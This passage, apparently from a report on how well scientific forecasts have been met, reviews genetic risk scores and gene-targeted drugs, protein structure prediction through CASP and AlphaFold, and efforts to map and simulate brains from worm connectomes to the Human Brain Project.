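Collins and many other geneticists expected a modest number of fairly common variants to explain much of the risk of each common disease. In their article on the project's implications, Collins and colleagues reported that researchers expected "five to ten" genes, and perhaps more, to be involved in diabetes. By 2010 geneticists had linked about 40 genes to diabetes and another 40 to obesity, but Connor reported that these accounted for less than 10% of the genetic variation in the two conditions. By 2024 geneticists had linked more than 600 regions of the genome to type 2 diabetes.

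When hundreds of variants each slightly raise or lower the risk of a disease, nearly everyone inherits a mixture of helpful and harmful ones. The effects mostly cancel out, so most people have close to average risk and learn little from a genetic test. Researchers trying to explain the disease also have hundreds of weak clues to follow, many of them in stretches of DNA with no obvious connection to it.

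In *Association Between a Literature-Based Genetic Risk Score and Cardiovascular Events in Women*, Paynter, Chasman and colleagues (2010) tested how well such variants could predict cardiovascular disease. They collected 101 variants that earlier studies had linked to the disease or to risk factors such as cholesterol, and counted how many risky copies each of 19,313 initially healthy white American women carried. They followed the women for a median of 12.3 years, during which 777 had a heart attack, a stroke or an operation to reopen or bypass an artery, or died of cardiovascular disease.

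The women had 102 risky copies on average, and most were within about six of that number. Each extra copy raised the risk by about 2%, so a woman with six more than average had a risk only about 13% higher. Over ten years, 3.0% of the third of women with the fewest risky copies had one of these events, compared with 3.7% of the third with the most.

Paynter and colleagues also measured what the score added to information doctors already had. They used the c index, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a woman who goes on to have an event than to one who does not. Random guessing would give a c index of 0.5.

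| Information in the model | c index |
|---|---|
| Genetic score alone | 0.523 |
| Age alone | 0.701 |
| Age and genetic score | 0.704 |
| Age and family history | 0.709 |
| Standard risk factors (age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking, diabetes) | 0.793 |
| Standard risk factors and genetic score | 0.793 |
| Standard risk factors and family history | 0.796 |

Asking women whether either parent had a heart attack before 60 was therefore more useful than testing 101 genetic variants. After adjustment for the standard factors, women who answered yes still had a 57% higher risk, while the genetic score no longer had any measurable effect. The advantage was modest, since family history improved the c index by only 0.003, which could have been chance. This result changes how John's case looks, because his father's early death had already given his doctor reason to worry about John's heart.

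Paynter gave two reasons for the failure in an interview that The Doctor's Channel reported. Many of the variants act through cholesterol and other factors that doctors can measure directly, and geneticists still knew only some of the variants that matter. The study also counted every variant equally, because nobody yet had reliable estimates of each one's effect.

Newer polygenic scores, which add up the effects of many variants, give each variant its own weight and sometimes use millions of them. In 2018 one such score identified 8% of people as having at least three times the normal risk of coronary disease. That is closer to what Collins had imagined, but the gain over ordinary risk factors is still small. In 2020 one team studying more than 350,000 British volunteers found that adding a polygenic score raised the c index from 0.76 to 0.78, while another found no significant improvement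 in two groups of Americans. In *Genetic Risk Score for Prediction of Coronary Heart Disease* (2023), Yun, Lim and Lee followed 48,941 Koreans and found that a score of 55 variants was associated with coronary disease in men even after allowing for family history. Unlike Paynter's score, the newer ones have been shown to add some information to a family history, but they can't yet replace the usual measurements.

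### From gene to treatment

A variant that predicts little can still lead to a good drug, because a drug can affect a protein far more strongly than the variant does. Collins made this point in his June 2010 talk, where he listed the first nine regions that genome-wide studies had linked to type 2 diabetes. Two of them contain genes for proteins that older diabetes drugs acted on. The best results of genetic medicine so far are treatments aimed at a particular gene or its protein, and most took a decade or more to reach patients.

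| Treatment | Genetic finding | First approval | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herceptin for breast cancer with extra copies of the HER2 gene | 1987 | 1998 | 11 |
| Glivec for chronic myeloid leukaemia | 1985 | 2001 | 16 |
| BRAF inhibitors for melanoma | 2002 | 2011 | 9 |
| Crizotinib for lung cancer with altered ALK genes | 2007 | 2011 | 4 |
| PCSK9 inhibitors for high cholesterol | 2003 | 2015 | 12 |
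| Drugs that correct the faulty protein in cystic fibrosis | 1989 | 2012 | 23 |
| Gene editing for sickle cell disease | 2007 | 2023 | 16 |

Some of these patients gained a great deal. Connor reported that Glivec had almost doubled five-year survival, to 90%. But the findings behind Glivec, Herceptin and the cystic fibrosis drugs predate the project, so they did not come from the genome sequence. Crizotinib arrived so fast because its maker was already testing it against another target, and it suits only about 5% of people with lung cancer, as Collins noted in *A genome story* (2010).

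Joyner and Paneth pointed out that the clues to PCSK9 inhibitors came from rare families with unusual symptoms, not from large studies of the general population. They also dismissed the cystic fibrosis drugs as having "modest effects but huge costs". That description was fair for most patients in January 2019. That October, the US regulator approved a three-drug combination that works much better and suits about 90% of patients, 30 years after Collins and others found the gene.

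The sickle cell treatment counts against scepticism about large genetic studies. Scientists had known since 1949 that the disease comes from a fault in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, but for decades they could do little with that knowledge. In 2007 genome-wide studies found that common variants near a gene called BCL11A help some adults to keep making the fetal form of haemoglobin, which works normally. Doctors now take a patient's blood stem cells, edit them to disable a switch that keeps BCL11A active, and return them, and the patient makes fetal haemoglobin again. In the main trial, 29 of 31 patients went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

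Explanations like the one for sickle cell disease have accumulated much faster than treatments. According to a chart in Collins's talk *Looking Back, Looking Forward* (2013), researchers knew the molecular basis of several thousand disorders, but only 250 of those disorders had a therapy.

In 2000 Collins expected medicine to be transformed in 15 or 20 years, which meant 2015 to 2020. In 2010 he told the news service HealthDay that most of the revolution lay "in the next 10 to 20 years", which moved the date to 2020 to 2030. Cystic fibrosis could have made him more cautious in 2000. He had helped to find the gene 11 years earlier, and patients still had no drug that corrected the faulty protein.

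## Protein folding: a goal that was given a measure, 1994 to today

In most people with cystic fibrosis, the faulty gene produces a protein that folds badly. A protein starts as a chain of amino acids, in an order that the gene specifies, and then folds into a three-dimensional structure that largely determines what it can do. In 1961 the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded protein could refold on its own. Its amino acid sequence must therefore contain the information for its structure, though *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) notes important exceptions.

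Biologists came to use "the protein folding problem" as a name for three questions:

- What structure will a given sequence take?
- What forces between the atoms decide that structure?
- By what path does the chain reach it?

The folding path is puzzling because a typical protein could take roughly 10³⁰⁰ different shapes. Trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe, yet some proteins fold within milliseconds, according to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020). (AlphaFold is the protein structure prediction system built by DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory.) Predicting structures is a prediction milestone, while accounting for the forces and the path is mostly explanation. A forecast that "the protein folding problem" would be solved could refer to any of these.

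### A contest with hidden answers

Researchers at first tested their prediction programs mostly on proteins with known structures, which made it easy to adjust a program until it gave the right answer. In 1994 the biologists John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis started a contest that removed this temptation, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). It takes place every two years, and Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) describe the steps in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*:

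1. Laboratories tell the organizers about structures that they are about to determine, or have determined but not yet published.
2. The organizers release the amino acid sequences of these proteins.
3. Research groups submit predicted structures, usually within three weeks. Automatic servers have 72 hours.
4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory structures.
5. The organizers publish all the predictions and analyses, and the groups meet to discuss them.

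*Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking* notes that the assessors do not know whose predictions they are judging. They also may not compete in the part of the contest they judge (CASP, 2026). The contest's funding is less independent. According to a forum post by boboviz (2025), Moult told the health news site STAT in July 2025 that Google DeepMind would make a gift to support CASP for about a year. This probably has little effect on the results, since even a favoured group would have to match structures it has never seen.

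CASP produces far more evidence than most forecasting exercises. In 2020, 97 research groups submitted over 67,000 predictions, and the assessors scored single-protein predictions on 96 proteins or parts of proteins. They score how close each prediction came, which gives more information than marking it right or wrong, so one round can be enough to tell a much better method from the rest.

In *CASP14*, Moult (2020) listed what such a test needs, including many targets, many participants, clear metrics and a "gold standard" to compare predictions with. The gold standard is probably the hardest part for other fields to copy. Laboratories can determine a protein's structure without relying on anyone's prediction, but researchers rarely have a comparable standard for checking an explanation. They can sometimes create one, as in a planted-problem audit, where one team hides a known flaw in an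 AI model for another to find.

### The score

CASP's main score for single proteins is GDT_TS, short for Global Distance Test Total Score. A program lays the predicted structure over the laboratory one and measures how far one particular carbon atom in each amino acid is from its proper place. The score is an average over four distances, which *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* gives as 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms:

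$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

Here *P*ₙ is the percentage of amino acids within *n* ångströms of their positions in the laboratory structure. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of an atom. If 60% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 75% within 2, 90% within 4 and 97% within 8, the prediction scores (60 + 75 + 90 + 97)/4 = 80.5.

A prediction with roughly the right shape can score well at the wide distances, but it needs accurate detail to score well at the narrow ones. A stricter version, GDT_HA, uses 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms instead. If 35% of the amino acids in the example were within half an ångström, the same prediction would score only 65 on GDT_HA.

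*AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020) gives a rough guide to the scale. Random predictions score about 20, predictions with the right overall arrangement score about 50, and predictions score above 90 only if the small details are right too. Even a perfect prediction would be unlikely to score 100, because the laboratory structures contain errors. Moult considers a score of about 90 competitive with experiment.

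GDT_TS is a proxy for an answer to the structure question only, not to the questions about the forces and the path.

### Two decades of slow progress, then AlphaFold

Scores rose slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*. Groups did best when they could start from the known structure of a related protein, and they still could not solve difficult proteins. On a chart DeepMind published, the best team's median score in the hardest category never got much above 40 between 2006 and 2016.

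The first real improvement came from studying evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may survive only alongside a matching mutation in the other. Researchers can compare the sequences of many related proteins, find pairs of amino acids that change together, and infer that they are close in space. This approach noticeably improved accuracy in 2016, according to *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker Basic Medical Research Award*.

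DeepMind entered in 2018 with the first AlphaFold. It used a neural network to turn such comparisons into likely distances between amino acids, then searched for a structure that fitted those distances. That year the best predictions scored above 60 even for the most difficult proteins. AlphaFold 2, entered in 2020, worked directly from the related sequences and repeatedly revised its own output. DeepMind trained it as a single system to predict the final structure accurately, using about 170,000 known structures.

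AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 on all proteins and 87.0 on the hardest ones. Other groups did better on only four targets. They had also improved, and by then automatic servers performed about as well as the best groups had in 2018.

### What people had expected

IBM had chosen to simulate the physics of protein folding. In December 1999 it announced a five-year, $100 million project to build Blue Gene, a computer that would perform more than a quadrillion operations per second. Peterson (1999), in *Simplicity makes for superfast computing*, reported that IBM would first use it "to model how proteins fold". Salon's *Blue Gene* (1999) described a much more ambitious first assignment, which was to solve the puzzle of how proteins fold.

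The forecast about the machine is easy to score. Blue Gene was due in 2005, and that year it was the fastest computer in the world but ran at a little over a quarter of the promised speed. The plan for proteins set no numerical target, so modelling the folding of even one small protein might have fulfilled it. By 2003 IBM was also looking for uses for the machine in climate research, finance and earthquake prediction (Crease, 2003, *IBM gears up to gene challenge*).

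More computing power eventually helped researchers study the path a protein takes as it folds. In 2011 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research, a New York company, used a computer built for the purpose to simulate 12 small, fast-folding proteins reaching their structures. But most proteins are larger and fold more slowly. According to *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun turning to statistics by about 2010, as it became clear that physics alone would not reach atomic accuracy without a revolutionary advance such as quantum computing.

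CASP's organizers also thought physics-based methods would be essential for atomic accuracy, so in 2008 they added a category for refining rough predictions. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded from the 2020 results that this assumption was apparently wrong.

In a 2018 post, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi predicted a median score between 70 and 90 at the 2022 round. AlphaFold 2 beat the top of that range two years early. AlQuraishi later said he had privately expected scores above 90 for most proteins only in the late 2020s. Even after hearing that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he guessed that its median was about 80. When some people on Twitter cited his 2018 post as a correct prediction, he told them it wasn't.

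Most other evidence of surprise is weaker because people were describing their expectations after the event. Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, said the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". *AI revolutions in biology* describes a solution that "most of us did not expect to happen in our lifetimes". Zhou, Litfin and Zhan (2023) argue instead in *3 = 1 + 2* that earlier work foreshadowed AlphaFold's success, including better predictions of distances within the protein and systems trained from end to end. They may be right that the necessary methods were available, but AlQuraishi, who had built one of the first end-to-end systems, still didn't expect the jump.

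After 2020, forecasters made a different mistake. Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021) covered the 2022 round, and 127 forecasters put the chance at 90%. Alphabet's DeepMind did not enter, so the answer was no and the forecast's Brier score was 0.81. One forecaster, who wrote an essay on Metaculus, had given 40%, mainly because they doubted Alphabet would compete, and scored 0.16. The crowd was right about the technology, since methods based on AlphaFold produced the big advance of 2022, but the question also depended on Alphabet's plans.

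### The dispute over "solved"

CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could 'revolutionise' medical research* (2020) announced that the problem was "largely solved for single proteins". The organizers' reason was that about two thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions scored above 90, a level at which the remaining differences between prediction and experiment are about as large as experimental errors. Some predictions may even have been closer to the protein's natural shape than the experimental results were. In seven proteins where prediction and experiment disagreed in small regions, an assessor found that 64 of the 105 amino acids involved were close to neighbouring molecules in the crystal, which had probably distorted the protein's shape.

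CASP had fixed its measure in advance but had only an informal idea of what score would count as solving the problem. A score above 50 usually means the overall fold is right, so Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who organize CASP, write in their review that the 2018 results already represented a solution to the problem "as classically defined, for most targets". The same judges could therefore date the solution to 2018 or 2020, depending on the score they required.

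Curry (2020), a structural biologist, objected to the word "solved" in the week of the announcement. In 2022 Peter Moore and three colleagues published a letter in *Science* titled "The protein-folding problem: Not yet solved". The main objection is that predicting structures does not explain folding. AlphaFold 2 relies on patterns it learned from known structures and related sequences. Biologists do not learn from it which forces hold a protein in shape or how the chain folds into that shape, and nobody can read its millions of parameters as a theory of folding.

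Lupas and colleagues (2021) replied in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that if the question is what structure a sequence takes, the demand for understanding is a matter of semantics. Lupas had been a CASP assessor, and AlphaFold's models had helped his group with a structure it had been stuck on for almost ten years. But he and his colleagues did not consider the folding problem as a whole solved, because a sequence also determines the path by which the protein folds, how it moves and what it binds to.

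AlQuraishi defended the word "solved" by distinguishing science from engineering. He considered a problem scientific if nobody knows whether there is a way to the goal, and engineering if experts know what pieces they need, even if assembling them takes enormous effort. He thought AlphaFold 2 had turned most of structure prediction into engineering, but that the folding process was still a scientific problem that might take 5, 10 or 100 years to solve.

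These people agree on nearly all the facts, including the scores and that the path is still unexplained. They mostly argue about which question the name "protein folding" refers to. A 2010 forecasting question about whether the problem would be solved by 2020 would have led to the same argument, but a question about whether the best group's median GDT_TS would pass 90 by then would have had a clear answer.

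### The latest rounds

In 2022 deep learning produced a similar leap for complexes, which are groups of proteins bound together. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) says that progress in the 2024 round seems "to have stalled", although for single proteins that is mainly because there is little left to improve. The table combines its results with the separate evaluation of complexes in *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*.

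| What groups had to predict | Results in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Mostly as close to the laboratory structure as experimental error allows |
| Protein complexes | Leading groups predicted slightly more than half to high accuracy |
| Antibodies bound to their targets | Impressive for one group, but poor on three of eight targets |
| Small molecules bound to proteins | Much better than an older method, but often short of experimental accuracy |
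| RNA, a chemical relative of DNA | Poor unless a similar structure was already known |
| Molecules with several distinct shapes | High accuracy for a previously unknown shape in one of ten targets |

The result for small molecules, which matters for drug design, depends heavily on the threshold. Researchers in that field usually count an error below 2.5 ångströms as success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist deciding which compound to make next would want 1 ångström. AlphaFold 3, a newer version that also handles small molecules, had a median error of just over 1 ångström, so about half its predictions fail the stricter test.

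Proteins that change shape are also difficult to predict. According to *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, AlphaFold correctly predicts the closed form of the enzyme adenylate kinase but misses the open form, which the enzyme also needs to work.

For the 2026 round, CASP chose categories where deep learning had not yet succeeded, including antibodies, RNA and proteins with few known relatives. Average scores could therefore fall even if the methods have improved. At the conference in Rome, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes, the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported on 30 November. The report gave rankings without accuracy scores, so it doesn't show how much the field has progressed since 2024.

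### Which milestones researchers reached

Researchers have reached the prediction milestone for most single proteins. In blind tests, AlphaFold 2 predicted new structures almost as well without a related structure to copy as with one.

Progress in predicting protein structures depended on decades of mapping. By 2020, laboratories had put about 170,000 structures in a public archive, compared with 180 million known sequences. In 2022, DeepMind released predicted structures for nearly all catalogued proteins. A forecaster who sets a map milestone for proteins should say whether such predictions count, since no one has checked most of them in a laboratory.

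Intervention, in this case the design of new proteins, developed partly separately from prediction. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed a protein with a fold not known in nature, made it and confirmed that it folded as intended. Biologists could design some new proteins 17 years before they could predict the structures of most natural ones.

The explanation milestone is the furthest from completion. Chemists know the main kinds of force involved, but according to *Pathfinder*, almost no computational method could predict folding paths accurately in 2023.

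A market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, is meant to cover explanation as well. In July 2025, traders put the chance of yes at 69% on *Will the protein folding problem be essentially solved before 2040?* A yes requires a detailed understanding of the folding mechanism, rules that predict a protein's structure from its sequence alone, and a program with a mean GDT_TS of at least 95. A commenter attributed these criteria to the AI model GPT-4.

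Some of these conditions are too easy. One requires a description of the interactions that drive folding, such as hydrogen bonds, but textbooks have described these for decades. The required score may be too high, because errors in the laboratory structures limit any program's score, and CASP's results for single proteins have levelled off not far above 90. The market could therefore resolve as no because of imperfect laboratory data, even if biologists had explained folding completely.

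## Brain maps and brain simulations, 1986 to today

Neuroscientists have no agreed measure of how well they understand a brain, but they can count the neurons they have mapped. In 1986 John White and colleagues in Cambridge, England, published a map, or connectome, of almost the entire nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. They cut worms into thin slices, photographed the slices through an electron microscope and traced each neuron from one photograph to the next, which took more than a decade. Other researchers have promised to go further and simulate brains in computers, but their forecasts have been much less accurate.

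### What the worm's wiring predicts

The 1986 map left a major gap among the neurons that run along the worm's belly. Researchers later used new images to help fill it, according to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009).

Biologists have used the wiring to work out, for example, how a touch on the head makes the worm back away. They have also used it to make some predictions. In 2017 one team calculated from the wiring which neurons the worm should need to control its muscles. The list included a neuron called PDB, which nobody had linked to movement. When the researchers destroyed it with a laser, the worms bent differently as they crawled.

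Predicting how signals spread through the whole network has gone much less well. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used genetically altered worms whose neurons switch on when light hits them and glow when they are active. They activated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded the others. The recordings, from 113 worms, covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the head.

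They then compared the results with a computer model based on the wiring. Pairs for which the model predicted a strong response did tend to respond more strongly. But over all pairs, its predictions were less accurate than predicting the average response for every pair (R² was below zero, where 1 would be a perfect match). Many directly connected neurons also showed no sign of passing signals to each other.

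One reason is that the wiring doesn't show how strong a connection is, or even whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. When Randi and colleagues chose the strengths and signs that fitted best, the model's predictions improved but were still poor. Another reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to neurons they don't touch. In worms with a mutation that disrupts this "wireless" signalling, neural activity matched the wiring somewhat better, and 53 pairs of neurons seemed to communicate only in this way. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presented a draft map of part of the wireless network in the same year, 37 years after the map of the wiring.

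The worms' neurons may not have behaved quite normally, because the researchers held the worms still and the altered strain crawls at less than a fifth of normal speed. Some of the model's errors may come from its assumptions about timing. But the directly connected neurons that pass no detectable signal are a problem for the wiring map under any model.

In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was planning to record from all the worm's neurons, wrote online that he would be extremely surprised if simulating the worm were still an open problem in 2020. The problem was still open that year. Software from OpenWorm, a volunteer project, includes all 302 neurons, but its developers have to guess many of the neurons' properties. A model from 2024 steers a virtual worm towards food using 136 neurons. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025,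 covers only a core group of the neurons behind forward and backward crawling.

### Markram's forecast

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, almost 300 million times as many as the worm. On 22 July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he could simulate a human brain within ten years, and that if he succeeded, he would send a hologram to talk to the audience. Exactly ten years later, *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) reported that he had not produced the simulation. Markram had named no judge and staked nothing, unlike the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who had an ongoing bet with the philosopher David Chalmers.

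By 2009 Markram's group was simulating a small piece of rat brain on a Blue Gene, a type of computer IBM had developed for studying protein folding. In 2015 the group published a simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons.

Markram's forecast is easy to score because the hologram shows that he expected a simulation that could hold a conversation. The word "simulate" alone would not have been enough. In November 2009 IBM researchers announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, which Markram called a hoax because its neurons were far too simple. Three years later, IBM researchers simulated 530 billion simple neurons, about six times as many as a human brain has. By neuron count alone, Markram's forecast would have come true seven years early. A forecast about simulating a brain therefore needs to specify how detailed the neurons must be and what the simulation must be able to do.

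### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Union began funding the Human Brain Project, with Markram as its director. In Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge who did not take part, doubts that the project would have received the money "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". The project's brochure, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, quotes a far more modest goal from 2012. The project therefore had two goals from the beginning, and a third became more important later.

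| Goal | Who stated it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade | Markram, in the project's first year | Not achieved |
| "Lay the technical foundations" for computer-based brain research and encourage a joint effort to understand the brain | The project's consortium, 2012 | Achieved, but almost any large project would have done so |
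| Build EBRAINS, a shared online platform of brain data and simulation tools | The project's later directors | Launched in 2019 |

The change of direction followed a revolt. In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the research on cognition, and a network of 18 laboratories left the project. More than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest. An independent committee told the project to restore the research and state its goals more clearly, and in February 2015 the board of directors voted to replace the three executives with a larger group.

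The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, having received €607 million of a promised €1 billion. BioTechniques' *The Human Brain Project* counts 155 participating institutions, over 3,000 papers and more than 160 digital tools. The project's atlas grew from 40 or 50 mapped brain areas to more than 200, according to IEEE EMBS's *Mapping the Impossible*. Some of the work reached patients through a trial with 356 people at 11 French hospitals, which is testing whether computer models of individual brains can help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start.

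Experts disagree about whether this amounts to success. A panel appointed by the European Commission concluded that the project had a "transformative impact" on several fields and contributed to "a better understanding of the human brain". EBRAINS, the project's successor, summarizes the panel's findings in its *Independent expert report* and has an interest in a favorable verdict. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, told Scientific American that he saw only "bits of the brain". Fred Wolf, who had left after signing the letter, expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and did not see one. John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative, defended collecting data when the steps to a larger goal are uncertain.

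The panel and the critics could all be right, because contributing to understanding is a much lower standard than making a breakthrough. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris, thought the project had lacked a list of reasonable questions to answer: "Basically, the 'goal' was to understand the brain."

### Maps with countable targets

Teams that set out to map a particular piece of brain have a much better record. Two of them published their main results about six months apart. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents FlyWire, a connectome of the whole brain of a female fruit fly. A connectome is a map of neurons and their synapses, the points where they pass signals to each other. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) presents MICrONS, which covers a block of mouse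 brain about the size of a grain of sand.

| | Worm, 1986 | Fly brain, 2024 | Block of mouse brain, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | 139,255 | 84,035 traced as separate cells, among more than 200,000 cells of all kinds |
| Synapses | About 10,000 | 54.5 million | 524 million |
| Reported work | More than a decade | About 33 person-years of correcting the computer's tracing | 12 days of slicing and six months of imaging, with correction still under way |

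Even these targets need definitions. Software found about 130 million synapses in the fly's brain. FlyWire's teams linked the sending side of 94% of them to a neuron they had checked, but the receiving side of only 45%. The map also leaves out electrical synapses, which the images were not sharp enough to show. Dorkenwald and colleagues still consider it complete enough to call a connectome, and most neuroscientists would probably agree. When Dorkenwald's team rechecked 826 neurons, the existing reconstructions scored 99.2% for accuracy. Researchers have since mapped a male fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord (Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome*).

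In 1979 Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the double helix, wrote that it was no use "asking for the impossible", such as the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. The mouse project, MICrONS, came close to this 46 years later. The team recorded about 76,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then sliced and imaged the same tissue. On a strict reading, Crick's forecast could still stand, because the block measured 0.93 cubic millimetres, the recordings covered only neurons that excite others, and by September 2024 the team had corrected the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's outgoing signals, of only 1,433 neurons.

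The American intelligence agency that funded MICrONS also hoped for something harder to measure, which was to improve machine learning by reverse-engineering the brain's algorithms. Machine learning has improved greatly since the programme began in 2016, but the map has contributed little to that progress.

### Predicting activity from wiring

Randi's results from the worm suggest that wiring alone is a poor guide to neural activity. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) got much better results by combining the wiring with information about the job the neurons do.

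"Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system" (2024) describes a model of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1.5 million connections. The connectome doesn't show how quickly each neuron responds or how strong each synapse is. The researchers assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike, which reduced the unknown values to 734. They set these values by training the model to detect motion in video clips, without using any neural recordings from real flies. Since training can end in different solutions, they trained 50 models and compared the predictions of the best ten with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

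Some of these neurons respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting darker. Biologists knew which change 32 types of neuron respond to more, and the models' median prediction was right for all of them. Guessing would have been right for about 16. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5, the fly's two best-known groups of motion-detecting neurons, detect the direction of motion and that the neurons feeding into them do not.

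Lappalainen and colleagues also tested simpler versions, which serve as baselines. A model with the real wiring but random values for the unknowns predicted the preference for brighter or darker light well, but the direction of motion poorly. Models trained on the task did poorly if they included only which types of neuron connect, without the wiring of individual neurons. Good predictions of both properties required the detailed wiring and training on the task.

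The 50 models fell into three groups according to how one type of neuron, T4c, behaved. In the first group, the neuron responded to upward motion, as it does in real flies. In the second it responded to downward motion, and in the third it had no preferred direction. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively, so the wrong models detected motion almost as well as the right ones. Anyone who judged the models only by their output could easily have accepted a wrong account of how flies detect motion.

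This was also a favourable case, because fly motion vision is one of the best-studied circuits in neuroscience and its job is clear. The results were already known, although the models had not been given them. The models' predictions for types of neuron that nobody has measured are a harder test. Seung (2024) made a similar forecast in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, reasoning from the wiring that six types of fly neuron help to detect shapes. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* argues that researchers will still need to disturb neurons in living flies to learn how signals travel across the brain.

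Researchers can also predict activity without using the wiring. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes an AI model that learned from recordings of neurons in mice watching videos. It reaches a prediction milestone but doesn't explain how the neurons produce their responses. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) got closer to an explanation in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*. Using the MICrONS map, they found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, within and between visual areas.

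### A whole mouse brain

A mouse brain has roughly 70 million neurons and about 500 times the volume of the MICrONS block. Imaging it with the same five microscopes at the same speed would take about 250 years. Checking the neurons would take over 16,000 person-years if each took as long as a fly neuron did, and mouse neurons would probably take longer because they are much larger. A forecast about the mouse connectome is therefore mostly a forecast about automation. AI already does most of the tracing, so the cost could fall quickly.

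Research funders have so far committed money to methods and to maps of parts of the brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health announced $150 million over five years to prepare for a whole mouse connectome. One project it funds is mapping a region that makes up 2–3% of the brain. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organization, wants to cut the cost of the whole map from billions of dollars to about $100 million. None of these plans includes a firm date for the finished map.

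Some leading researchers have chosen other goals. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) profiles Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind FlyWire. Bock is building a service that will make smaller maps for other biologists, and does not plan to map another "Mount Everest".

Anyone who forecasts a date should specify what share of the synapses must be linked to neurons at both ends, since the fly map would fail a strict test. They should also not expect the map alone to explain much. *In Silico* warned in 2021 that models based on a mouse connectome might be severely limited without information on electrical coupling, the properties of individual neurons and the chemicals that change how they respond.

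### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

More data would help less if the methods for analysing it do not lead to understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscientists' methods on the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that engineers understand completely. It ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console.

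Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors, or tiny switches. This "connectome" was accurate enough for a computer to simulate the chip running games. Jonas and Kording treated the transistors as neurons and three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as behaviours.

They also knew what a good explanation would look like, because engineers describe the chip in levels. Transistors make up logic gates, gates make up parts such as adders, and these parts together carry out one instruction after another. The methods found many patterns but did not reveal these levels.

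| Method | Result on the chip | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the parts by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Disable one part at a time | 186 transistors are essential to just one game | They do general jobs, such as adding numbers |
| Compare a part's activity with the picture on the screen | A few transistors seem tuned to the brightness of the last pixel | The examples have no direct role in setting it |
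| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products |
| Infer which regions influence which | Some real influences | The method missed others |
| Reduce all the activity to a few patterns | Some patterns match the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | This is correct but explains little about how the chip computes |

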